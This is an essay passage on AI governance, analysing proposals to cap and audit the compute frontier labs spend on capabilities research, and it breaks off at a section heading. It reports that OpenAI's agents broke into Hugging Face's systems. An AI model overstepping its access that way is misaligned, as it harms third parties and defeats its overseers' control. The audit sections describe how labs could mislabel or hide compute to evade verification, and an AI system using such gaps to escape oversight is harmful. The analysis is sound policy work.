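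Both invented reports use whole percentages. In a fleet like OpenAI's, one percentage point over two weeks is about 5.8 million GPU-hours, enough to pretrain DeepSeek-V3 twice. A regulator that cared about runs of that size would need figures with at least one decimal place.

Other research takes 4% of the normal lab's total compute, or about 6% of its research compute. That happens to match the share Anthropic reported for safety work in its July snapshot, though the two categories aren't identical.

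Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a report every two weeks. Besides the shares and conversion ratios, it would explain how the lab and its auditor reached the estimate, list discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and estimate the error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities research, picked at random and weighted by the compute they used. A project that took 10% of this compute would have about a 96% chance of appearing in the sample, while one that took 1% would have about a 26% chance. A lab could still hide capabilities research among these projects, but it would have to keep each hidden project small.

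The example report's published chart doesn't show internal inference separately, a figure Chan and colleagues want to know. Dean and Larsen divide it between capabilities and safety work, and the chart also combines pretraining and experiments in a single box. This grouping protects commercial secrets and gives enough detail to check a limit on capabilities research, but a reader couldn't tell whether agents had replaced people in the lab's research. A separate line for internal inference would fix that, but it would also reveal more to competitors.

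### What counts as capabilities research?

The category clearly includes training more capable models, running experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, and internal inference that supports any of these. Dean and Larsen are less clear about the boundary. In one place they count work with "any positive capabilities effects", but in another they leave out research whose effect on capabilities is "minimal". A safety experiment that helped slightly with capabilities would count only under the first wording. They think the exact definition matters little as long as a lab can't use its other internal compute in ways that greatly improve capabilities.

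Westover and Sheffield set two requirements for a definition. Restricting the compute it covers should slow AI progress substantially, even if companies redescribe their work to escape the restriction, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity. The simplest definition that meets both requirements counts everything an AI company does.

Westover and Sheffield still prefer to leave some work out, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". Labs could then use their remaining compute to improve safety, and outsiders would keep getting access to new products, which spreads power and information about what models can do. Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping one or both exceptions if they made the definition too hard to apply. They don't worry much about jobs that use little compute.

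The exceptions are hard to apply to interpretability research, for example, which studies what happens inside a model. Suppose a team runs a model on a million prompts to find the internal patterns that appear when it lies. If the team only builds a lie detector, the experiment looks like narrow safety work. But the same method might also reveal which training examples teach a model to reason well, and another team might then use it to choose better data. By then, the lab may already have classified the experiment as safety research in a published report.

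The lab could correct the old report, or it could count the experiment as capabilities research from the start because someone might reuse the method. The second option fits Westover and Sheffield's preference for overcounting in doubtful cases. But under a cap, overcounting can hurt safety research by making interpretability compete with model training for the same limited compute.

Evaluations are even closer to capabilities research. To find out whether a model is dangerous, a lab might build a set of simulated hacking tasks and use 2 million GPU-hours to test the model on them. Testing a finished model for this purpose is plausibly narrow safety work. But if the lab then uses the tasks for reinforcement learning, that training is clearly capabilities research, and the log would list the same dataset for both jobs.

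The original tests are harder to classify. If researchers used the scores to decide which version of the model to develop further, the tests helped make it more capable even if no model trained on the tasks. A definition that errs toward overcounting would probably include all 2 million GPU-hours. A sensible compromise would be to count tests that guide a model's development and exclude tests of the finished model, but the lab would have to record why it ran each test.

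Some product work, such as adapting a model to one bank's forms, seems narrow enough to leave out. Making models cheaper to run seems too broad to leave out, because the savings also apply to the lab's own agents and to reinforcement learning. So does improving a coding assistant, if the lab's researchers use it to write experiments.

These disputes would matter little in a report on the normal lab. If half of its "other research" were really capabilities research, the true capabilities total would be 68% instead of the reported 66%. After reallocation, the same mistake would mean a true total of 25.5% instead of 20%, over a quarter more than reported. A definition that is good enough for describing a lab's compute use may therefore be too loose for setting limits on it.

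### What the reports would make possible

Lifland argues that nearly every plan for pacing, short of switching off the chips, needs these reports. One plan would stop labs from using their newest models for AI research for a fixed number of months. To check compliance, an auditor would have to know that no internal job was running a restricted model and that the lab wasn't getting the same help from models it served to customers or from another company's models. A rule requiring approval before large training runs would similarly depend on knowing what the lab's other chips were running.

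If regulators delayed only the large training runs, researchers would keep finding better methods through experiments. Lifland warns that the unused improvements would accumulate into what he calls a software overhang. Capabilities could then jump suddenly when regulators approved a run. Other companies or countries could also steal the methods in the meantime. This is a strong reason to report experiments as well as training runs, even for people who don't want a cap.

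Dean and Larsen hope that if one lab slowed down voluntarily, credible reports would encourage others to follow. They also hope that later regulation would be quicker to write if companies had already tested a process. Lifland considers publication desirable but not essential, since the auditors could check the records without it. He says he has medium confidence in the overall argument.

### How much time would a cap buy?

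A cap would limit the share of a lab's compute that goes to capabilities research. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do AI research even faster. The estimate holds only if such a loop is coming and a shortage of compute would slow it.

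The second assumption has a large effect on the answer. Cutting capabilities research from 66% of a lab's compute to 15% leaves it with less than a quarter of what it had, a reduction by a factor of 4.4. The table below isn't Dean and Larsen's model, but it shows how long a year's worth of progress would take with that much less compute:

| How the speed of research depends on compute | Time needed | Delay |
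|---|---|---|
| In proportion to compute | 4.4 years | 3.4 years |
| With the square root of compute | 2.1 years | 1.1 years |
| With the cube root of compute | 1.6 years | about 8 months |

A cap on the share also allows more compute as the fleet grows. If a lab's fleet quadrupled every year, 15% of it would equal 66% of the original fleet after about 13 months. A regulator that wanted a longer delay would have to keep lowering the cap or limit the absolute amount of compute instead.

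AI Futures Project, the research group behind these proposals, had modelled a stricter rule in August in *How to pace the US frontier*. Labs would have to give at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities. The model assumes that the rule begins once AI has fully automated software engineering, which the group's members expect, at the median, between 2027 and 2030. It also assumes that the safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. These assumptions were made for the August rule, not the 15% cap, but a forecast for either depends heavily on when automation arrives and how much other work also advances capabilities.

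The August minimums also need a rule about idle chips. They add up to 95%, so a lab with 7% of its fleet idle couldn't meet them even if it did no capabilities research. Calculating the shares from busy chips only would solve this, but it would give labs a reason to report busy chips as idle.

AI Futures Project proposed a different way to handle the problem of defining safety research, which was to require labs to publish it. Compute would count toward the 25% only if the lab released the results and, with some exceptions, the code. A lab that used this compute for capabilities would be paying for research that every competitor could also use. Researchers might keep the lab's best methods out of their safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to the lab's real models. The group therefore suggested starting with a minimum of 5%, low enough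 to be tolerable even if labs used all of it for capabilities.

Dean and Larsen say they published their proposal quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail. They also think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

### Burden and gaming

Logging every job for a report every two weeks should be manageable, because most of the raw data probably exists already and reviewers can concentrate on the largest jobs. In a fleet like OpenAI's, a job of 1,000 GPU-hours would be about 0.0002% of a two-week total. Any exemption for small jobs should have a cutoff that applies to whole projects, since a lab could easily get around a per-job cutoff by splitting its work, and 10,000 jobs of that size would use 10 million GPU-hours. People would still have to judge doubtful cases, and that work would grow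 if labs had a cap to avoid.

Labs could also evade the rules without lying outright. Dean and Larsen worry most that a lab might do research on compute the report doesn't cover, or label capabilities work as something else. For example, a lab could pay another company to generate training data and then leave that company's chips out of its own total. AI Futures Project proposes that labs agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Dean and Larsen propose that each lab state explicitly in its report that it isn't using outside compute or mislabelling its research in these ways. A chief executive who had to make that statement would have a reason to investigate first.

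The statement would be more credible if a false one brought a large penalty. Dean and Larsen would first put the reports in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move them to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation as soon as possible. The move matters because SB 53's penalties are tiny for a frontier lab. Even then, they don't think their basic method could verify a real slowdown without stronger auditing.

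The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, also wants labs to publish how they divide compute among pretraining, reinforcement learning, other research and customers. It argues that the public interest outweighs commercial sensitivity. But it opposes a legal mandate for these figures and would limit mandatory disclosure to information about managing risks. That would avoid a new burden, but labs with the most to hide could withhold the figures.

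### Is a cap the right limit?

AI Futures Project admits that a constant cap would slow research most while AI systems were still relatively weak, although extra time would be more useful later, when the systems were more dangerous and could also help with safety research. The group would therefore measure capabilities regularly and adjust the required shares.

Another option is to delay the use of new models for research. In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (posting as elifland and romeo, 2026) judge caps to be about as good as such delays or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while a delay has more effect in the long run, so they would ideally use both, but if one were much easier to get adopted, they would support that one. They were responding to Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who prefers blocking internal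 use of new models.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that labs not cross certain limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A compute cap would cover reinforcement learning, but it wouldn't prevent a lab from building a dangerous model with the compute the cap still allowed.

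IFP's more basic concern is that slowing AI could also delay new medicines and economic growth. IFP would move compute away from automated AI research only if that research crossed a risk threshold set in advance. Progress could then still be much faster than it is today. This would avoid an unnecessary slowdown, but regulators would have to notice that the threshold had been crossed, and they might notice too late if capabilities were improving quickly.

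A cap on American labs might also help China catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at roughly four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped completely, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. A 15% cap is milder than a complete stop, so by that estimate China would need somewhat more than a year. The United States could lift the cap if its lead became too small, provided that officials could measure the lead accurately enough.

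## How could an auditor or regulator check the reported figures?

A lab writes its own allocation report, and it has a reason to distort the numbers if a cap or a public promise depends on them. Lifland says an auditor would need to check that the compute visible to the auditor was used as the lab reported, and that the lab isn't using other compute in secret. The second check is harder because the auditor can't inspect machines it doesn't know about.

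### Subtracting what the auditor can explain

The basic test is reconciliation. The auditor works out how many chip-hours the lab had and subtracts the ones it can explain:

Unexplained GPU-hours = available − declared and confirmed − confirmed idle

Scher and Thiergart (2024) call this compute accounting in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The lab passes if the unexplained hours of computing are too few for anything the rules forbid.

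Suppose a lab has one million H100s and reports on two weeks of use:

| | GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Available (1,000,000 chips × 336 hours) | 336.0 million | 100% |
| Confirmed research | 211.7 million | 63% |
| Confirmed customer traffic and misuse checks | 84.0 million | 25% |
| Confirmed idle time | 23.5 million | 7% |
| Unexplained | 16.8 million | 5% |

At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the unexplained 5% could do about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is seven times the compute DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, more than twice the EU's threshold, and a quarter of the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If the lab put the same 5% into one continuing run in every two-week period, the run would pass the American threshold during the fifth report.

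A remainder of this size would usually have an ordinary explanation, such as jobs that crashed before the software logged them. But the regulator has to decide how large a remainder to tolerate, and the more it tolerates, the larger the run that could go unnoticed. The remainder would have to be below about 2% to rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP within one reporting period. If the run were spread over a year, the remainder would have to average less than 0.1%, and accounting for a million machines is unlikely to be that exact.

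The remainder can be zero even when the report is wrong. If the inventory leaves out 50,000 chips, those chips can supply the same 16.8 million GPU-hours without appearing in the sum. The hours also balance if the lab labels a capabilities experiment as safety research. The auditor therefore needs several kinds of evidence, preferably from people and machines the lab doesn't control.

| Evidence | What it can confirm | What it can't show | Status |
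|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories and invoices | How many chips the lab pays for, and which types | What the chips did; chips missing from the books | Financial auditors use invoices; compute audits are a proposal |
| Cloud suppliers' records | Chips, hours and the rough type of work | Why the lab ran a job | Suppliers use them for billing; regular reports to regulators are a proposal |
| Scheduler logs | Who started which job, where and for how long | Whether the lab labelled it honestly | Labs use them internally; regular outside audits are a proposal |
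| Power data | How hard a site is working | Which job is running | Sites have meters; using them to verify compute is a proposal |
| Sampled project review | Whether labels fit the work | Work missing from the log | Proposal |
| Re-running part of a job | Whether a declared job gives the declared result | The job's purpose; undeclared jobs | Small pilots |
| Staff interviews and whistleblowers | Purpose, and sometimes hidden work | Exact amounts | In use |

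*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sorts verification methods into six largely independent layers, three that rely on hardware and three that rely on people. The paper is about agreements between rival countries. A regulator checking a company under domestic law has an easier job because it can send inspectors into the company's buildings.

### Counting the chips

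The chip count comes first because the auditor subtracts everything else from it. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that no one removes any. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if inspectors had access.

The auditor also needs to know when each chip started work. If 100,000 of the million chips came online halfway through the two weeks, the lab had 16.8 million fewer GPU-hours than the table assumes, and the whole remainder disappears. A mistake about when one large delivery started work could create a false alarm or hide a real problem.

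Remote checks are less precise. Nvidia is adding location checks to a tool for tracking its chips, mainly to prevent smuggling. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the company has given no start date and that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best. The checks could show that a chip is in the wrong country, but not which building it's in.

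### What cloud suppliers could report

An auditor can check a lab's figures against its cloud suppliers' billing records, which the lab doesn't control. Suppliers can also measure how much data moves between machines without opening a customer's files, and this gives a clue about the kind of work being done. Scher and Thiergart explain that large training runs need fast links among thousands of chips, while serving a model efficiently takes groups of dozens to a few hundred.

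A supplier could therefore report "about 40 million GPU-hours, mostly large-scale training" without seeing any prompts, code or model parameters. This would help confirm the total, but it would do much less to confirm the split between research and serving customers, because generating attempts for reinforcement learning looks a lot like answering customers' questions. It also wouldn't separate safety experiments from capabilities experiments.

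A regulator would have to combine reports from several suppliers, since Anthropic alone rents from at least four. Seferis and Fist's *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* argues that cloud suppliers could probably detect work that a customer had arranged to avoid a rule. But Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI get most of their compute from their parent companies, so their suppliers' records would be much less independent.

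Combining the reports would also be easier if everyone counted the same way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that cloud suppliers already give customers tools for tracking their usage, but there's no generally accepted standard for compute accounting. It wants suppliers to report usage in a common format. Without shared rules like the ones financial auditors use, a compute auditor might only be able to check that a lab followed its own method.

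### Logs, meters and samples

Scheduler logs are the most detailed evidence, and many large companies already keep them by project, according to CSET. Their weakness is that the lab writes them. An auditor can compare the logs with suppliers' bills, but the lab could still change a job's description later.

A remedy is to make the lab commit to its records before it knows which ones the auditor will check. The lab could regularly send the auditor a digital fingerprint of the log, which would no longer match if anyone edited an entry. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes random checks of records fixed in this way, which keeps the amount of checking low. The fingerprint would not reveal a label that was wrong from the start.

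An auditor can use power meters to check the idle time the lab reports. At 1,450 watts per chip, the invented fleet draws up to 1,450 megawatts. The 70,000 chips that the lab calls idle would draw about 100 megawatts if they were working hard, so meters on those racks should show whether they are. A single meter for the whole fleet would be much less useful. The unexplained 5% corresponds to about 73 megawatts, and an auditor's estimate of normal use could easily be off by that much because a busy chip's power use varies with the job.

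Scher and Thiergart suggest calibrating the meters. Inspectors would get temporary access to the code, watch the lab run its usual jobs, and record the power use and network traffic. They would look at the code again only if the readings later changed. Scher and Thiergart rate this as highly feasible within two years, but warn that operators could probably disguise their work if inspectors had never seen the code.

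Dean and Larsen would have each report describe 30 randomly chosen projects, which reviewers could examine to test the labels. If none is mislabelled, the reviewers can be 95% confident that less than about 10% of the compute outside capabilities research is mislabelled. Lowering that limit to 1% would require reviewing about 300 projects and finding none mislabelled. Both figures assume that reviewers can recognise any mislabelled project, which is doubtful for something like interpretability research.

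### Declared and performed operations

The figures are harder to reconcile if the auditor counts operations instead of hours. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The declaration can be honest, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. But the gap of 5 × 10^24 FLOP is enough to pretrain DeepSeek-V3 one and a half times, and an auditor who accepts repetition as the explanation without checking could miss another job.

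An auditor can't confirm how a lab used its chips from total GPU-hours alone. A training run that needs 10^25 FLOP of useful arithmetic takes about 7 million GPU-hours at 40% utilisation and about 10.5 million at 27%. Both rates are believable, so if the lab declares 10.5 million hours for the run, the auditor can't tell from the total whether the run was inefficient or whether 3.5 million hours went to something else.

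The training code should help an auditor because it shows which results the chips recalculate. Recalculating every result once adds only about a third to the usual arithmetic. In Scher and Thiergart's example, the chips did 50% more arithmetic than usual, so the auditor should ask what accounts for the rest of the increase.

Another approach is to limit what some chips can do. An operator could connect 128 chips to each other with fast links but give the group only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still serve customers, but it couldn't efficiently join a large training run, whatever its utilisation. Scher and Thiergart think operators could do this within a year using existing technology, though better methods for training across distant machines might make the limit ineffective. The limit also wouldn't stop small experiments, since 128 H100s at 40% utilisation can do about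 6 × 10^22 FLOP in two weeks.

### Re-running part of a job

In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training runs, and later proposals build on it. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, the operator keeps a transcript of each run, including the data, the settings and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way. A verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats a short stretch of training and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint. The verifier has to do this somewhere both sides trust not to leak the model.

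The verifier needs much less compute than the lab, but still a lot. Suppose a lab divides a run of 10^26 FLOP into 1,000 equal segments, and 5% of them didn't happen as declared. Re-running 10 random segments would give the verifier a 40% chance of picking at least one false segment, and re-running 60 would give a 95% chance. Re-running 60 segments would take about 4.2 million GPU-hours, or 12,500 H100s for two weeks. If they all match, the lab probably did the training it declared, but the verifier still doesn't know whether the lab labelled the run correctly or did other training elsewhere.

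Matching results exactly is also difficult, because different chips round numbers differently and the small errors build up. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* solved this for three types of Nvidia chip by calculating at higher precision, then rounding and sharing some of the rounding decisions. The two models tested had 23 million and 117 million parameters, and DeepSeek-V3 has over 5,000 times as many as the larger one.

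Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot system the company is building to re-run work on a rack of Nvidia H200s, with devices that copy the traffic between machines. Another company, Lucid Computing, has a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. Both projects are sensible, but a rack holds dozens of chips rather than a million. In the LessWrong discussion of the system overview, a commenter suggests starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. That order would leave research compute, the part outsiders know least about, until last.

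### Checks built into the hardware

Some Nvidia chips already have a security feature called Confidential Computing, which protects a program and its data from the rest of the machine and can help prove which program ran. *IMMACULATE* (2026) puts the slowdown from such secure hardware at about 20% on the H100. At that rate, a lab with a million chips would lose the work of roughly 170,000 to 200,000 of them. Baker and colleagues add that existing chips may not be secure enough, so a government that distrusted the supplier might want different ones.

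*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes adding a separate processor to each AI chip, sealed in a secure enclosure, to check what the chip is doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a scheme in which each device would issue a receipt for the FLOP it contributed to a result. Software would add up the receipts and report to the regulator only that, for example, a model took less than 10^26 FLOP. The designers still have to work out how to count compute that enters a run indirectly through its training data, which is also the issue in the dispute over whether to count synthetic data.

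In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that most versions of this hardware were two to five years away, though engineers might need less than two years to design one that fits onto existing chips. Two years later, nobody seems to have it ready. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) instead recommends equipment that operators could quickly add to existing data centres. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), David (in Somerville) wrote on 1 December that the technical tools still weren't ready to deploy. David isn't an expert, but the size of the pilots supports this claim.

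False alarms could be as damaging as missed violations. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a LessWrong post, warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if a verifier treated every bug as cheating. But if a lab could blame every odd reading on a malfunction, the checks wouldn't deter anyone. The post proposes that both sides agree beforehand on a series of steps that reveal more and more information until they establish whether the cause was error or malice. The unexplained 5% in the invented fleet needs to be investigated in the same way.

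### Asking the people who work there

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Staff can explain why the lab ran an experiment, which meters and invoices don't show, and some may know about machines missing from the inventory. Outsiders learned that OpenAI's Superalignment team hadn't received its promised compute because people familiar with its work talked to journalists.

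Baker and colleagues consider these methods relatively simple and ready to use, but can't say how well they work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A few executives might keep a secret that a hundred engineers couldn't. Staff may also remember roughly what happened but get the quantities wrong, so a tip is most useful when it directs the auditor to particular logs.

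METR already interviews lab staff. California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but it may not protect an employee who reports only that the lab overstated the share of its computing power used for safety.

### How much confidence an audit can give

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four assurance levels that would show readers how far to trust an audit:

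- AAL-1 matches the best practice of early 2026. Auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them.
- AAL-2 involves more private information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at the organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading labs.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 would provide still more confidence, and at AAL-4 an auditor could rule out significant deception. Neither is feasible yet.

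AAL-2 might be enough for a report that describes how a lab uses its compute. A cap requires something closer to AAL-4, because the lab would gain a lot by deceiving the auditor.

Brundage and colleagues include compute allocation in the information auditors should be able to see. A lab could show especially sensitive records to only a few members of the audit team, who would work on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI now host embedded evaluators, which shows that labs will accept outsiders on the premises, but OpenAI's current programme doesn't cover compute allocation.

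To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between an AI company and an auditor. Standard terms would stop labs from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and a separate body would supervise the auditors. Brundage and colleagues also want new ways to pay for audits so that auditors depend less on the companies they check. Reducing this dependence is the hardest problem, because there are only a few frontier labs and each is a very valuable client.

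A lab's internal auditors could do some of the routine checking. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that such a team reports to the company's board and can have continuous access to logs without taking them off the premises. But the auditors would still work for the lab. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mix of an in-house chief auditor and outside specialists. For compute, the internal team could reconcile every report, and the outside specialists could repeat the work for a few randomly chosen weeks.

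Auditors also need their own compute. In 2026, METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long, so METR used AI to read them. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that this cost roughly $400,000 in API credits. METR also had to ask OpenAI repeatedly to raise its rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

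At that top rate, an auditor's AI could read a million job records of 10,000 tokens each in 25 minutes, so a large fleet's logs aren't too long to check. The bigger worry is that OpenAI, the company under investigation, decided how fast the investigators could work. An auditor with its own budget and a choice of models from several companies would be in a much stronger position. People would still have to check a sample of the AI's conclusions.

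More compute can't always make up for missing access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated three kinds of audit. Extra data and compute helped most when the auditor was measuring a model's bias between two groups. When the auditor had to detect whether a developer had swapped in a false answer, access to the model's internal workings was decisive. These were audits of models, and the first two used small ones, so the results may not carry over to compute logs. Still, they suggest that an auditor who suspects manipulation should ask for better access before more compute.

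The Hugging Face investigation shows how limited access can be even after a serious incident. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and covered seven questions agreed beforehand. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

### Could auditors limit the error to 6%?

Dean and Larsen estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error in a compute report to about 6%, even if a lab were under heavy pressure to cheat. They have little confidence in the details of their proposal, and nobody has yet tested it on a frontier lab's computing fleet.

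The estimate is believable for a lab that cooperates. Suppliers' bills would confirm most of the total, and if about 50 project reviews found no mislabelling, auditors could say with 95% confidence that less than 6% of the sampled compute was mislabelled. They would have much less evidence about a lab determined to cheat. Brundage and colleagues don't think auditors can yet rule out significant deception, and the pilots that might change this are still very small.

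The effect of a 6% error depends on whether it is 6% of the reported capabilities compute or 6% of all the lab's compute. Under a 15% cap, the first would mean a true share of 15.9%, which hardly matters. In the second case, the true share could be 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows. At that share, if research speed depended on the square root of compute, the delay to a year's worth of progress would shrink from 1.1 years to about nine months.

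Honest mistakes should partly cancel out from one report to the next, but a cheating lab would err in its own favour every time. In the invented fleet, 6% of all compute is about 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP every two weeks, or about 7.5 × 10^26 a year. A cap with that margin of error could still slow a lab considerably, but it couldn't rule out a hidden training run several times larger than the American threshold.

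## What do compute figures say about the pace of AI progress?

A regulator with a perfectly accurate compute report still wouldn't know how quickly a lab's models were improving. The pace of improvement depends on the compute used in each final training run, the lab's total research compute, and how efficiently training turns compute into capability. These can change at very different rates.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a model's overall capability as "effective compute":

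Effective compute = training compute × compute multiplier

The multiplier measures how much the lab's methods have improved. If researchers get the same result from half as many operations, the multiplier doubles. A run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP then produces a model that would previously have taken 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The lab finds such methods by running experiments, so its research compute can grow quickly and its models can keep improving while its final runs stay the same size.

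*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP would match one of 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP from a year earlier.

Other estimates are much lower. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became 44 times as efficient over six years, or about 1.9 times as efficient each year. But their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the American legal threshold, and they didn't test reinforcement learning or any lab's secret methods. The large gain from data is still informative because filtering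 text and generating synthetic data take research compute that may not appear in the final run's total.

### Kaplan's account and Google DeepMind's

Kaplan argues that algorithmic progress has caused most of the recent growth in capabilities, which is how most of Anthropic's 2026 models could stay below 10^26 FLOP. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer might remain at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single run, even if it did not limit the pace of its research. He also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These claims are compatible because labs need compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning even when no single run is very large.

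Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a 10^25 FLOP threshold for large developers, so it has a policy interest in this argument. But its embedded evaluators could check what Kaplan wrote about the size of the company's runs.

Google DeepMind's account gives compute a larger role. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that the lab had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. When one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the lab's trend, DeepMind credited more compute and organisational investment. In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits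 AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

Kaplan and DeepMind could both be right about their own labs. To test DeepMind's explanation, an outsider would need the training compute for Argon and its predecessor, as well as their scores.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration

METR measured progress at Anthropic with AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index puts models and tests on one scale, using this formula from Ho and colleagues:

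Score on a test = σ(steepness × (model's capability − test's difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. If the steepness is 1, a model whose capability is one unit above the difficulty scores 73%. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. The fit lets researchers compare an old model with a new one that took mostly different tests.

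METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. A single scale can also hide specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one involving images.

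Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The shape of the trend is also open to dispute. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. In a later comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. Epoch AI had found that the best score on its index began growing about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. nostalgebraist attributes that change mainly to OpenAI, while Anthropic's own acceleration came in late 2025.

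METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind these conclusions.

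Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" that depends partly on what caused the acceleration. According to Cotra, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Automation must also be a plausible explanation, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

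### Tadepalli's reply: who bought the chips?

Tadepalli argues that METR gave AI too much credit because it didn't separate out the effect of research compute. Researchers, human or AI, come up with ideas and write the code to test them, but they need compute to run the tests. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

Speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

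If AI lets a lab's researchers do twice as much work while research compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If the lab also doubles its research compute, progress speeds up by a further factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.37, for a combined factor of 2.

When twice as many ideas are waiting to be tested, an extra chip is worth more to the lab than before. In this formula, the value of an extra chip falls back to its old level only when research compute has also doubled. A lab that can still buy chips at the old price, and values progress as much as before, should therefore keep buying until its research compute has doubled.

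AI then gets 55% of the credit for their combined effect and compute gets 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%, as Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) explains:

- AI: 80% × 0.55 = 44% of the acceleration.
- Additional research compute: 80% × 0.45 = 36%.
- Other causes: 20%.

Those shares correspond to factors of about 1.33, 1.26 and 1.14 in a total speed-up of 1.9. If Anthropic's research compute had kept growing at its old rate, progress would have sped up by a factor of about 1.5 instead of 1.9. Tadepalli therefore thinks the result is an argument for rules that restrict research compute.

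This disagreement is partly about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the chips only because AI had made them more useful, the extra compute is a consequence of AI. Someone asking what would have happened without AI should therefore attribute the extra compute to AI, but a regulator considering a cap on research compute needs to count it separately.

### Does the AI share really fall below half?

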